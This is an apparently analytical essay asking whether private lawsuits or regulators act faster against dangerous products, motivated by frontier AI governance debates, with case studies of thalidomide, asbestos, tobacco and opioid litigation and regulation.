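# Private lawsuits and regulators as checks on dangerous AI deployment: which acts faster, and how well

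## Three ways the law can stop a dangerous product, and how to measure their speed

American law has three main ways of dealing with a company that sells a dangerous product. Injured people can bring a private lawsuit, alone or as a class, for money or a court order. A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue on behalf of the public. A regulatory agency, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), can make rules for a whole industry and penalise companies that break them. All three can lead to a product being made safer or taken off the market, but they start at different points and take very different amounts of time.

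Scholars of law and economics have long debated which of the three works best. The question has returned with artificial intelligence (AI), where companies release new products every few months. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives one reason to look to the courts, which is that regulators may not keep pace with fast innovation, whereas a court can judge each case on its merits after harm has occurred. The paper still favors regulation if only one can be used. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replied that the prospect of paying for harm should be the main control on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The simpler claim that private lawsuits are the faster check underlies this disagreement. Testing it requires knowing what happens in each route and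 defining "fast".

### One injury, three routes

Suppose the thermostat in a new model of electric heater sticks and a heater burns a child. The parents can sue under tort law, the rules (mostly state law, and largely made by judges) that oblige people to pay for harm they wrongfully cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out the main grounds. To prove negligence, the parents must show that the maker owed the child a duty of care, that the maker failed to take that care, that the child suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the failure caused the injury directly enough for the maker to have foreseen it. Under strict liability, the maker pays even if it took every care. In product liability, a prominent form of strict liability, the parents must show that the heater was already defective when a commercial seller sold it and that the defect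 caused the burn, but they don't have to show that anyone was careless. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that product liability actually mixes strict tests with negligence-like ones, in proportions that vary from state to state. They also found little case law on whether software is a product. The most common answer in 2024 was no, unless the software came inside a physical object.

The parents open the case with a complaint, which states the facts they allege and their legal grounds. The maker will usually reply with a motion to dismiss, arguing that even if every allegation were true, the law would give the parents nothing. If the judge disagrees, the case moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The parents may then see for the first time what the maker's engineers wrote about the thermostat. After discovery, the parties settle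 or go to trial. A jury can award compensation and, for especially bad conduct, punitive damages, which are additional money meant to punish and deter. The loser can appeal.

Most claims settle before judgment, so no single number gives the length of a lawsuit. In the federal courts, U.S. Courts (2026) put the median civil case at 6.9 months from filing to its end in the year to June 2026, but at 33.7 months from filing to trial for the cases that got that far. The shorter figure is unstable. A year earlier it stood at 22.5 months, and in that same year the stock of cases more than three years old fell by half, so the clearing of old mass litigation probably pushed it up. The time to trial has stayed between 28 and 36 months for six years. Some courts are much quicker: Tata (2026), in *2 'Rocket Dockets' And The Rules That Propel Them*, gives medians to trial of 16.4 months in southern Florida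 and 17.9 in eastern Virginia, the two fastest federal districts of 2025. An appeal adds about a year. In the Ninth Circuit, the busiest federal appeals court, the median was 11.9 months in 2025, according to Duane Morris' *9th Cir 2025 Annual Report*. Adding medians is crude, but a federal case that goes all the way takes something like four years, and a very fast one a little over two. (Most injury suits run in state courts, which these figures leave out.)

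If the parents win, the court usually awards them damages, meaning money. A judge can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, sometimes before trial, but this is less common. Even a quick award of damages to one family leaves the heater on sale, unless the maker withdraws it for fear of similar suits.

If the heater has burned hundreds of children, their families will sue in many different courts. A 1968 statute lets a panel of judges transfer federal cases with common questions of fact to a single court for all pretrial work, as HSF Kramer's *New mass tort procedural rules have taken effect* (2025) explains. This is called multidistrict litigation. One judge decides the shared legal questions and supervises discovery for everyone. A few early trials of single cases, known as bellwether trials, give both sides an idea of what the rest are worth, and a mass settlement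 often follows. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026) counted 205,540 pending cases on 3 August 2026, in 162 groups before 140 judges. Twenty-one of those groups held 94 per cent of the cases, and one of them, over talcum powder, held 68,914. HSF Kramer put multidistrict cases at more than half of all pending federal civil cases in late 2025, though the official counts for summer 2026 imply about 43 per cent. Pooling cases avoids a great deal of repetition, but claims that are ready for trial early have to move at the group's pace.

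The attorney general can sue without representing an injured child. The office can usually issue a subpoena, a demand for documents or testimony, before it files a case, so it may read the engineers' memos while the parents are still defending their complaint against a motion to dismiss. Its complaint would typically rest on a consumer-protection statute. It might allege that the maker advertised the heater as safe for nurseries, and it would ask for civil penalties, which go to the state, and an order about future conduct. Such cases often end in a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order and can enforce.

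The terms of these settlements can look much like regulations, and Morriss, Yandle and Dorchak (2008), in *Regulation by Litigation*, object to them for that reason. Nobody publishes a draft or invites comments, judges examine a settlement less closely than a contested case, and the terms bind only the companies that signed. After the states settled with the big tobacco companies, new cigarette firms outside the agreement took market share from those inside it. But one of the book's examples shows why a public body that wants to act quickly might sue anyway. In the late 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted lower emissions from heavy diesel engines, but it had recently changed its standards, and by statute each new set had to apply for at least three model years. In 1998 the agency therefore sued every company that made such engines in the United States and announced that it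 would refuse to certify new engines that used the disputed software.

The ordinary agency route is slower to start. An agency can act only where a legislature has given it a mandate, so if no existing statute covers the heater, lawmakers must first pass one. The agency then publishes a proposed rule, takes comments, revises the text and issues a final rule, which affected companies can challenge in court. Inspections and penalties come after that. Once the rule is in force, however, it applies to every maker, including future ones, and the agency can penalise a maker for a faulty thermostat before anyone is burned. Some agencies have a stronger power: they can keep a product off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. The company then loses sales while it waits for approval, but the public is not injured by the product during the delay, as can happen under the other routes.

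The routes also affect one another. Courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, which helps the parents. But a federal law can hurt them through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, including state tort law.

### Posner's four dimensions

*Regulation (Agencies) versus Litigation (Courts)*, by a federal appeals judge (Posner, 2010), gives the usual framework for comparing agencies and courts. It has four dimensions: whether control comes before or after harm, whether it works by rules or standards, whether experts or generalists run it, and whether public officials or private parties enforce it. A rule is specific, like a speed limit, while a standard, like "take reasonable care", leaves the judge or jury to weigh the circumstances. Agencies tend towards early control, rules, experts and public enforcement, and courts tend the other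 way on all four.

Timing affects speed most directly. Posner notes that a court cannot act until someone brings a case, often long after the dangerous activity began. The choice between rules and standards favors courts, because a rule takes time to write, while the duty of reasonable care already covers products that no lawmaker has thought of. Private enforcement also helps because an injured family can sue without legislative funding or political approval, and Posner thinks agencies are far more exposed than courts to pressure from interest groups.

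Attorney-general suits fall between litigation and regulation. Posner describes an intermediate arrangement in which public officials or private firms bring cases and courts enforce a statute without an agency; most antitrust enforcement works this way. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same volume, Kessler (2010) treats regulation and litigation as the ends of a continuum. Kessler traces the practice of suing for settlements that set highly specific rules for a defendant's future behaviour to the 1990s. An attorney-general suit that ends in such a settlement starts as litigation but results in rules like those a regulator would set.

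| | Private lawsuit | Attorney-general suit | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before or after harm | After | Usually after, but the settlement governs future conduct | Before, by rule or approval; also after, by penalty |
| Rules or standards | Standards, such as reasonable care | Standards in the complaint, rules in the settlement | Mostly rules |
| Who decides | A judge and often a jury, with expert witnesses | A judge, or the negotiators on both sides | Specialist staff, with review by judges |
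| Who enforces | Injured people and their lawyers | An elected or appointed state officer | Public officials |

These are tendencies, and Posner lists exceptions. Courts can issue injunctions before harm occurs, and the FDA applies an open-ended safety standard when it decides whether a new drug may be sold.

### Starting and stopping the clock

Speed here means the time between two dated events, so a claim about speed is meaningless unless it names both. The starting date could be when the company learned of the danger, when evidence of it became public, or when the product first injured someone. Starting from the company's knowledge best measures how long people faced an avoidable risk, but outsiders often learn that date only years later, from documents produced in a lawsuit. Starting from public evidence is fairer to courts and agencies, which cannot respond to a danger hidden from them.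 The date of the first injury is usually easier to establish, but an agency with the power of approval, if it does its job, acts before that date.

The time the law takes to act can be measured up to any of at least five events. The earliest is the first filing, which shows only that someone has complained. Next may come the first disclosure, when hidden facts reach the public and buyers can protect themselves. Another is the first binding order, which lets a court or agency punish a company for carrying on as before. A verdict for damages does not do this, since the company can pay and change nothing. An industry-wide change of conduct is better evidence that people are safer. A fall in harm is the ultimate goal, but it is the hardest to credit to any one cause.

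The choice of endpoint can reverse the answer. Suppose the parents sue three months after the burn and win damages after four years, while an agency says nothing for a year and then needs two more to finish a rule for all heaters. The lawsuit is much faster if we measure the time to the first public step. The agency is faster if we measure the time to the first order that binds the industry, which the lawsuit may never produce. People often compare the time to file a lawsuit with the time to finish a rule, but those are different endpoints, so the comparison doesn't show which is faster.

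### Thalidomide in the United States

Thalidomide, a German sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, is the clearest case of an agency acting before any lawsuit could. It caused severe birth defects, most visibly missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports 17 cases in the United States and more than 2,500 in Germany.

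The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the drug in September 1960. In an oral history published by the FDA, Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed the application, recalled that her supervisors gave it to her because she was new and sleeping pills looked easy. Under the law at the time, the drug would be approved automatically unless the FDA objected within sixty days. Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, all found gaps in the application. Many of the doctors' reports were more like testimonials than studies. The FDA sent a letter calling the application incomplete, the company sent more material, and the FDA found more gaps.

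Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. She asked for proof of safety, and then reasoned that a drug that harmed adults after some months might harm a fetus exposed for up to nine months. The company's only relevant study covered use late in pregnancy, and it offered a warning on the label instead. The application was still pending on 30 November 1961, when Richardson-Merrell reported that the German maker was withdrawing the drug. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its application on 8 March 1962.

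No lawsuit could have matched this. The company had hoped to start selling the drug by Christmas 1960. If it had, the first harmed children would have been born around the summer of 1961, since the drug does its damage early in pregnancy. A family that sued on the day of the birth, in a court as fast as the fastest federal district of 2025, would have reached a jury near the end of 1962, about a year after the drug had left the German and British markets. The real suits were far slower. Papers Past's *Drug Firm Sued For Thalidomide Damage*, a newspaper report of March 1964, describes a claim for twins born in January 1962, with seven more suits to follow. In June 1971 a Los Angeles jury ordered the company to pay $2 million to a nine-year-old girl. Her lawyer called it the first American court judgment over thalidomide, according to Press' *Thalidomide judgment* (1971).

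British families waited about as long, and the drug had been on sale in Britain since 1958. The Thalidomide Trust's *History of Thalidomide* records that the families of 62 children began proceedings in 1962 and settled in 1968 for 40 per cent of the assessed damages. A final settlement in 1973 covered another 367 children. In Germany, the drug's maker ended sales itself, without a court or regulator doing so. The paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the company of his suspicions on 15 November 1961 and announced them at a medical meeting five days later. The company withdrew the drug on 26 November, eleven days after his first warning.

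The FDA's record looks worse if we measure to a later endpoint. Richardson-Merrell could hand out pills without approval in unregulated clinical trials. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* recounts that the company sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. The FDA had a list of thirty or forty investigators that it thought was complete. The company sent its first warning letters, in December 1961, only to the investigators it had named. The FDA asked for the full list on 11 April 1962, more than four months after the news from Germany, and then sent inspectors to the doctors one by one. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* notes that the American public was only learning of the danger that summer. Kelsey's account for the FDA traces ten affected births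 to pills from the trials and seven or more to pills obtained overseas. That count may be low. Wadman's *Lawsuit Blames Thalidomide for More Birth Defects* reports that some fifty years later 13 Americans sued four companies, alleging that the drug had harmed more people in the United States than anyone had thought.

The outcome also depended partly on luck, because Kelsey had no evidence of birth defects before the news from Germany, and a less stubborn reviewer might have accepted the warning label. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and by putting clinical trials under FDA supervision. Critics blamed the stricter rules for a drop in new drug approvals, which fell from an average of 46.2 a year before the change to 15.7 in the decade after it, by Tantibanchachai's figures. An agency that can stop a dangerous drug before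 sale can also delay a useful one.

### Two ways to misread the record

Dates of filings and rules leave out what companies did because they expected a lawsuit or a rule. If a heater maker adds a second thermostat on its lawyers' advice, no case results, and a historian who counts cases will miss a safety improvement that tort law produced. Weil emphasizes that the expectation of liability shapes a company's decisions, and that actual awards matter only as far as they sustain that expectation. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that the slowness of litigation can itself deter companies, since they dread years of it. Regulation has a similar effect, because a company may redesign a product when a rule is only a proposal, or to head off a statute. Anyone who credits lawsuits with the changes made in fear of them has to do the same for regulation. Researchers can look for these effects by comparing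 companies' conduct before and after the threat of liability changes.

Famous lawsuits are also a biased sample. People sue in large numbers over products that agencies failed to stop, because few people are injured when an agency succeeds. Posner describes product liability as a fail-safe for when the FDA has let an unsafe drug through. Suppose agencies keep ninety of a hundred dangerous products off the market, and the other ten lead to major lawsuits. A study of those ten would find that the courts acted before the regulators every time, and it would omit the ninety. Asbestos, tobacco and opioids became famous through such lawsuits, so they are good evidence of how long lawsuits take but poor evidence of how often agencies fail. (Litigated cases are unrepresentative in other ways too, which Kessler notes economists have known since the 1980s.) Studying only famous regulatory successes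 would create the opposite bias. Thalidomide is famous in America because an agency succeeded, and a list of the FDA's celebrated refusals would overstate the agency's record just as much.

### What the claim requires

To say that private lawsuits are the faster check on dangerous products is to say that they are faster, and also that they are a check. Each half needs support, and together they rest on six premises:

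1. *Private lawsuits bind companies sooner than attorneys general or agencies do.* Weil, for all the confidence in liability, does not rely on this one. New doctrines of strict liability and punitive damages "may indeed move too slowly" if they have to emerge from litigation, and Weil would have legislatures write the liability rules in advance. That puts a lawmaking step, with its own delays, in front of the lawsuits.
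2. *They change conduct.* A company can respond to a verdict by fixing the product. It can also pay, raise its prices and carry on.
3. *Enough money is at stake.* On purely financial grounds, a company will remove a danger if the likely cost of suits, meaning the chance of having to pay multiplied by the sum, exceeds the cost of removing it. Small losses spread over many people may bring no suit at all unless the victims can combine their claims, and liability insurance blunts the incentive.
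4. *They bring hidden facts to light.* Discovery gives plaintiffs access to a company's files. The public gains only if the contents leave the courtroom, and most cases settle.
5. *Courts judge technical risk well enough.* Posner doubts that generalist judges and juries do this reliably. Weil answers that a jury has one advantage over any regulator: by the time it decides, the system has failed, and the manner of the failure is evidence of how risky it was.
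6. *They reach the worst harms.* A company cannot pay out more than it has, so damages give it no financial reason to guard against harm beyond that amount. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and the problem has been central to the economics of liability since Steven Shavell's comparison of liability with regulation in 1984. Weil's remedy is to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, which works only if the smaller accidents come first.

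## How long lawsuits and agencies took with asbestos, tobacco and opioids

Asbestos, cigarettes and prescription opioids led to some of the largest litigation in American history, and they are the usual evidence that courts will act against a dangerous product when regulators won't. Cases this famous cannot show how often agencies fail, but they can show how long courts and agencies took to act. This section measures the time from the first published evidence of harm to the first suit, the first plaintiff's win, the first binding rule, and the fall in use or harm.

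### Asbestos

Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral that American industry put into insulation, roofing, car brakes and children's toys. Breathing its fibres can scar the lungs, a disease called asbestosis, or cause mesothelioma, a rapidly fatal cancer of the lining of the chest and abdomen. Diagnosis usually comes twenty to forty years after exposure.

According to the economist White in *Asbestos and the Future of Mass Torts*, British medical journals described and named asbestosis in the 1920s, and American and Canadian insurers stopped selling life insurance to asbestos workers at about the same time. In 1931 the British government began to regulate safety in the asbestos industry, monitor its workers and compensate those disabled by asbestosis. No court did anything comparable for another forty years. But the early rules did little to limit asbestos use, and in 1970 Britain was still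 using almost twice as much per head as the United States.

American asbestos consumption rose from 100,000 tonnes in 1932 to 700,000 in 1951, although safer substitutes for many uses were available from the 1930s. The people with the heaviest exposure mostly could not sue. In the 1930s, many states set up workers' compensation funds, which paid injured employees without a lawsuit and in return barred them from suing their employers. Asbestos producers lobbied for low payments and strict conditions. In some states the deadline for a claim ran from the date of exposure, so it could pass decades before the worker fell ill. Some producers examined their workers and kept the diagnoses from them.

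Workers who installed asbestos could sue the company that made it, even if they worked for another company, but until the 1960s they had to prove negligence, which was difficult. Then many states adopted strict liability for products, and independent studies firmly linked asbestos to cancer. Producers began putting mild warnings on insulation in 1964 and on sacks of fibre in 1969. These warnings came before any asbestos user had won a case against a large manufacturer, and White links them to the change in the law.

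Clarence Borel, who had installed insulation in Texas since 1936, brought the first successful lawsuit against manufacturers of asbestos products. Another Texas insulation worker had sued in 1966 and lost. Borel sued a group of manufacturers in October 1969 and died of mesothelioma before the trial. A jury found for his family in 1971 and put the damages at about $79,000. In 1973 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the verdict in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products*. It held that a manufacturer must know as much about the dangers of its product as an expert would, and must warn the workers who handle it. Over the next decade plaintiffs brought 25,000 more asbestos suits.

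Federal workplace limits came in the same few years. Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970, and the agency quickly set a maximum of five fibres per cubic centimetre of air, due to fall to two in 1976. Even at two, a worker would breathe in about 10 million fibres in an eight-hour day. Later studies found that the two-fibre limit did not prevent asbestosis, but OSHA, by then more attentive to industry, did not change it until 1983. That year it issued an emergency limit of 0.5, which the Fifth Circuit blocked after a legal challenge. A lasting reduction came in 1986.

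By White's figures, American asbestos consumption peaked at 750,000 tonnes in 1974 and fell 97 per cent, to about 25,000 tonnes, by 1994. The peak came one year after the *Borel* ruling and about two years after the first OSHA limits, and White concedes that this timing makes it hard to draw conclusions. White still gives liability most of the credit for the decline, because the agencies achieved little for the rest of the 1970s, while lawsuits multiplied and manufacturers removed asbestos from many products.

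There are two reasons to doubt that ranking. First, White describes the regulators of the 1970s as largely ineffective, but they issued some bans. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most spraying of asbestos insulation in buildings in 1973, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned asbestos in wall-patching compounds in 1977. Second, White's own comparison with Europe shows a similar decline in asbestos use in Britain, where victims brought few suits. A losing plaintiff there had to pay the defendant's costs, lawyers could not work for a share of the winnings, and punitive damages were not available. Yet between 1970 and 1985 consumption per head fell by 84 per cent in Britain and 82 per cent in the United States. White dates the sharp European fall to the 1990s, when countries adopted bans, but most of the decline in the British and German figures came before 1985.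 The European numbers are rough, since White estimated them from the value of imports and American prices. Something common to both countries, such as the medical evidence or cheaper substitutes, probably caused much of the decline.

The better evidence for litigation's effect comes from the late 1980s. Between 1985 and 1990, American asbestos consumption per head fell by another two-thirds, while British consumption per head fell by only an eighth. No general American ban was in force for most of that time, and the Reagan administration had halted the Consumer Product Safety Commission's efforts. Manufacturers knew that the EPA was preparing a ban, which may explain some of the difference, but fear of lawsuits is also a plausible reason.

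Deaths are a worse guide to what the lawsuits achieved. In 1998 mesothelioma killed 1.85 people per 100,000 in six European countries and 1.0 in the United States. The American rate had peaked in the 1990s, and researchers expected the European rate to double within twenty years. The gap mainly reflects how much more asbestos Europeans used, rather than the effect of American lawsuits. Because the disease develops long after exposure, most people who died in 1998 had breathed the fibres between about 1958 and 1978, and for most of that period no plaintiff had won anything.

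European countries banned asbestos first. Switzerland acted in 1990, ten others followed with full or partial bans during the decade, and in 1999 the European Union adopted a ban that took effect in 2005. The EPA had issued a broad ban in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit threw most of it out in 1991 because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. The EPA did not appeal or attempt another ban after the ruling. In 2016 Congress removed the requirement to show that milder measures would fail, and in March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported.

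That rule still stands. The steelworkers' union challenged its multi-year phase-out in USW's *Petition for Review* (2024), while chemical companies objected that the ban went too far. In 2025 the EPA considered rewriting the rule but dropped the plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, dismissed every challenge on 19 November 2026 because none of the challengers had shown the kind of injury that gives a right to sue. Gelman (2026) notes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that the judges never considered whether the rule was sound, and that asbestos already in buildings remains unregulated. Bans of this kind remain vulnerable on appeal. Two months before the dismissal, the same court struck down the EPA's rule on methylene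 chloride, a solvent, as Bergeson (2026) reported in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*.

### Tobacco

No American agency had clear power over cigarettes when evidence emerged that they were harmful, so this case compares how quickly private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and legislatures acted.

A study in Massachusetts linked heavy smoking to cancer in 1928, but the general public learned of the link only in the early 1950s. Ira Lowe, a factory worker with lung cancer, sued R.J. Reynolds in St Louis on 10 March 1954. Measured by first filing, private litigation was much faster than regulation, but Lowe's suit failed, as did the hundreds that followed. *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation* (Engstrom and Rabin, 2021), a history of the tobacco and opioid cases by two Stanford law professors, found that no smoker won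 for forty years.

The tobacco companies had decided never to settle, because a single payment might attract thousands of claims. A plaintiff needed experts in several branches of medicine and in advertising, and most of the early plaintiffs' lawyers worked alone. The companies' lawyers questioned plaintiffs' old friends, neighbours and former spouses under oath about everything from eating habits to churchgoing. Only about two dozen cases reached trial. In those cases, the companies argued that smokers had knowingly taken the risk, while also denying that the risk existed, and juries mostly sided with them.

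Among early suits by smokers, Rose Cipollone's came closest to making cigarette companies pay damages. She sued in 1983 and answered questions for four days, including whether she bit her fingernails. After her death a jury awarded her husband $400,000, but an appeals court set the award aside. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that a 1969 federal law on cigarette warnings barred most claims that the companies should have warned smokers better, though claims of deliberate deception could continue. The government's warning label had thus become one of the industry's best defences. The family dropped the case that autumn, a few months before a second trial, because its lawyers had spent more than $500,000 of their own money.

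In 1994 about sixty plaintiffs' firms, many of them rich from asbestos cases, each put in $100,000 to bring a class action for some 90 million smokers. The Fifth Circuit broke up the class in 1996 because state laws differed too much. Later that year a Florida jury awarded $750,000 to Grady Carter, a smoker who had lost half a lung to cancer, ending the tobacco industry's run of court victories. Appeals kept Carter from collecting until 2001. By January 2007 the companies had paid judgments in only six individual smoking cases.

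Florida later became an exception. In 2006 its supreme court threw out an award of about $145 billion to a class of smokers, but it let class members sue individually without proving again that smoking causes disease or that the companies had concealed the danger. Even with those points settled, plaintiffs had won only 102 of 258 trials by July 2019. The companies had also won 102, and the rest had ended in mistrials.

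The attorneys general moved much faster. Mike Moore of Mississippi sued on 23 May 1994 to recover what the state had spent on treating poor smokers. Because the plaintiff was a state, the companies could not blame it for choosing to smoke. Experienced private lawyers ran the case for a share of the proceeds. Most other states soon filed their own suits. Four states settled in 1997 and 1998 for about $40 billion, and the remaining 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998, which provided for $206 billion over 25 years. That agreement came four and a half years after the first state suit, whereas 42 years passed between Lowe's complaint and Carter's verdict.

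The agreement banned cigarette billboards and advertising aimed at children, limited brand sponsorship and closed three industry bodies, including the Tobacco Institute. It also required the companies to publish internal documents and pay for a national campaign against smoking. It let the states spend their money as they chose, and few spent much of it on reducing tobacco use. North Carolina gave $42 million to tobacco farmers. Between 2000 and 2019 the states spent 2.6 per cent of their income from the settlement and tobacco taxes on prevention and helping smokers quit.

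The economists Joni Hersch and Kip Viscusi argue that the payments work like a tax on future smokers. The companies' annual payments depend on how many cigarettes they sell, so they pass the cost on in the price, and people who smoke after 1998 pay for the illnesses of people who smoked earlier. Prices rose by more than $1.10 a pack between 1998 and 2000. This makes little sense as punishment for past deception, but it does improve health, because a 10 per cent rise in price reduces smoking by 3 to 5 per cent, and by more among the young. It also gives the states a financial interest in cigarette sales.

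Smoking began to decline long before the settlement. Consumption per adult peaked in 1964, the year the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The share of adults who smoked fell from about 42 per cent in the early 1960s to about 25 per cent in 1997, and then to 14 per cent by 2019. More than half of that fall came before the settlement, when smokers had lost almost every case. Public information, taxes and bans on smoking indoors explain that part better than lawsuits do.

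Federal regulators were also slow, partly because a court stopped them. The FDA issued rules for cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court held in 2000 that Congress had never given it the power to do so. Congress gave the agency that power in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, forty-five years after the Surgeon General's report. Before then, the main federal measures were warning labels, which Congress required from 1966, and the removal of cigarette advertising from television.

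Public enforcement in court could also be very slow. The federal government sued tobacco companies for fraud in 1999. After a nine-month trial, the judge ruled in 2006, barring the words "light" and "low tar" from packets and ordering the companies to publish corrections. The corrections began to appear in November 2017, after years of argument about their wording.

Britain relied on legislation and taxes, with almost no mass litigation. The one large group action by smokers with lung cancer collapsed in 1999. The government took cigarette advertising off television in 1965, about five years before Congress did so. A 2002 Act banned most of the remaining advertising, though the American settlement removed cigarette billboards about four years before British law did. By July 2007 smoking was illegal in enclosed workplaces throughout the country. About 45 per cent of British adults smoked in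 1974 and about 14 per cent in 2019, the same as in the United States. A country can reduce smoking this far without making tobacco companies pay for the harm, if its legislature is willing to act.

### Opioids

Opioids are a better test of agencies, because regulators had extensive powers from the start. Purdue Pharma needed FDA approval to sell OxyContin, a strong slow-release painkiller, and got it in late 1995. The FDA also let the company state that slow release was "believed to reduce" the drug's appeal to abusers, although no clinical trial had tested that. By 2000 newspapers were reporting that people crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once.

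Other agencies also missed chances to act. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had a database that tracked controlled drugs from factory to pharmacy but made little use of it to find suspicious flows. Between 2003 and 2013, the DEA authorised a sharp increase in oxycodone production. The FDA approved 27 new opioids between 2009 and 2015. Engstrom and Rabin call the record a "colossal failure" of executive-branch personnel. Congress had given the agencies enough authority to act, but they did not use it well.

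The first private suit followed the news reports by about a year. In April 2001 a lawyer in Ohio sued Purdue over the death of Jackie Burton, then dropped the case eighteen months later. By January 2007 plaintiffs had brought more than 1,400 suits. Courts dismissed many of them, and in December 2003 Purdue issued a press release headed "65-0". The company argued that a manufacturer has a duty to warn the doctor rather than the patient, that the doctor would have prescribed the drug anyway, or that the plaintiff had broken the law by abusing it. One New York law firm obtained $75 million for about 5,000 clients in 2007, or about $15,000 each before fees, but the terms were secret. Engstrom and Rabin knew of no individual who had won against Purdue at trial.

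West Virginia's attorney general sued seven weeks after the Burton family and settled in 2004 for $10 million. In May 2007 another 26 states and the District of Columbia settled for $19.5 million. Purdue also pleaded guilty to a federal crime, accepted a court order not to misrepresent OxyContin's risks, and paid more than $600 million, which the federal prosecutor put at 90 per cent of the profit on the drug during the period of the offence. Public enforcement had produced a binding order and a serious penalty six years after the first suits. OxyContin's sales rose from $1.5 billion in 2002 to almost $3 billion in 2009.

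The larger wave of suits began in 2014. More than 2,700 cities, counties, tribes and hospitals sued manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies, and in December 2017 federal judges grouped their cases before Judge Dan Polster in Ohio. Nearly every state sued as well, mostly in its own courts. Trial results were uneven. Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson in 2019, but the state's supreme court overturned the judgment two years later. Most of the money came from settlements. In 2022 Johnson & Johnson and the three largest distributors completed a settlement worth up to $26 billion, which requires the distributors to detect and stop suspicious orders. CVS, Walgreens and Walmart then agreed to pay almost $14 billion, and other companies' settlements brought the total to more than $50 billion.

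Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019. Its first plan would have protected its owners, the Sackler family, from further suits, but the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024 that a bankruptcy court could not grant that protection without the claimants' consent. A judge approved a new plan, worth about $7.4 billion, in November 2025. It set aside more than $850 million for individual victims, with payments to start in 2026 at the earliest, 25 years after the Burton suit.

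Opioid prescribing began to fall well before the second wave. It peaked at 81 prescriptions per 100 people in 2010, the year Purdue made its pills harder to crush, and had fallen to 71 by 2015. But many users switched to heroin and then to illicit fentanyl, and total opioid deaths kept rising into the 2020s and did not fall sharply until 2024.

Engstrom and Rabin warn against treating opioids as a second tobacco. Opioids relieve severe pain, while cigarettes have little medical or social value. People who lose access to opioids may turn to something deadlier, whereas the substitutes for cigarettes are legal products that a government can tax and regulate. Raising opioid prices would also do less good, because insurers pay much of the bill. Under the tobacco formula, a manufacturer could raise its prices to pay a state, and the state's health programmes would bear much of the increase. A faster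 lawsuit that only cut the supply of pills might have caused deaths, at least in the short run. Opioid users needed treatment as well as fewer pills, and a settlement can pay for treatment only if its terms control how governments spend the money.

Engstrom and Rabin still think the second wave of opioid lawsuits did good by drawing attention to the problem and prompting others to act. They cite new federal prescribing guidelines in 2016, limits on first prescriptions in more than a dozen states, and Purdue's decision in 2018 to stop promoting opioids to doctors. The timing is consistent with their view, but also with the simpler explanation that governments and plaintiffs were both responding to the rising number of deaths.

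### Captured agencies and late courts

White defends litigation by arguing that asbestos producers got regulators to serve the industry's interests but could not do the same with the courts. Some evidence supports this. OSHA left an asbestos limit in place after studies had found it inadequate. In the OxyContin case, political appointees reportedly overruled career prosecutors who wanted to charge Purdue's executives with felonies in 2007. Congress left cigarettes almost unregulated for decades. Judges, by contrast, became more willing to rule against the asbestos companies after learning how the companies had behaved.

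But industries also kept lawsuits from succeeding. Asbestos producers shaped the compensation systems that barred their own workers from suing. Tobacco companies and Purdue outspent their opponents, and federal law gave them some of their defences. Courts also caused some of the delay that people blame on regulators. After the Fifth Circuit struck down the EPA's asbestos ban in 1991, the agency took thirty-three years to replace it, although for most of that time it did not try. Nine years passed between the FDA's defeat in court over tobacco and the Act that reversed it.

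The money these lawsuits produced often did not reach the victims. Of the first $70 billion that defendants and insurers spent on asbestos, $41 billion went to lawyers on the two sides. That left about 41 cents in the dollar for claimants, most of whom, by several estimates, were not impaired. One large settlement paid $263,000 to residents of Mississippi and $14,000 to Pennsylvanians with the same disease. The states' tobacco settlement paid nothing directly to smokers, and most of the opioid money went to governments. Engstrom and Rabin accept that when governments sue in the victims' place, the suits cannot compensate the people who were hurt, though they may still deter companies.

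These cases give little support to the claim that private lawsuits are the faster check. Private plaintiffs sued over cigarettes forty years before attorneys general did, and over OxyContin seven weeks before, but in both cases attorneys general obtained the first large settlements and the first binding terms. Private suits put heavy pressure on an industry by themselves only with asbestos, and plaintiffs first won there about half a century after doctors had named asbestosis. Agencies did no better where they lacked power, as with tobacco, or failed to use it, as with opioids.

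| | Asbestos | Tobacco | Opioids (from OxyContin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published evidence | 1920s | 1928; widely known from the early 1950s | 2000 |
| First private suit | 1966, by an insulation worker against manufacturers | 1954 | 2001 |
| First private plaintiff's win | 1971, upheld in 1973 | 1996; an earlier award did not survive appeal | None known at trial against Purdue by 2021; group settlement in 2007 |
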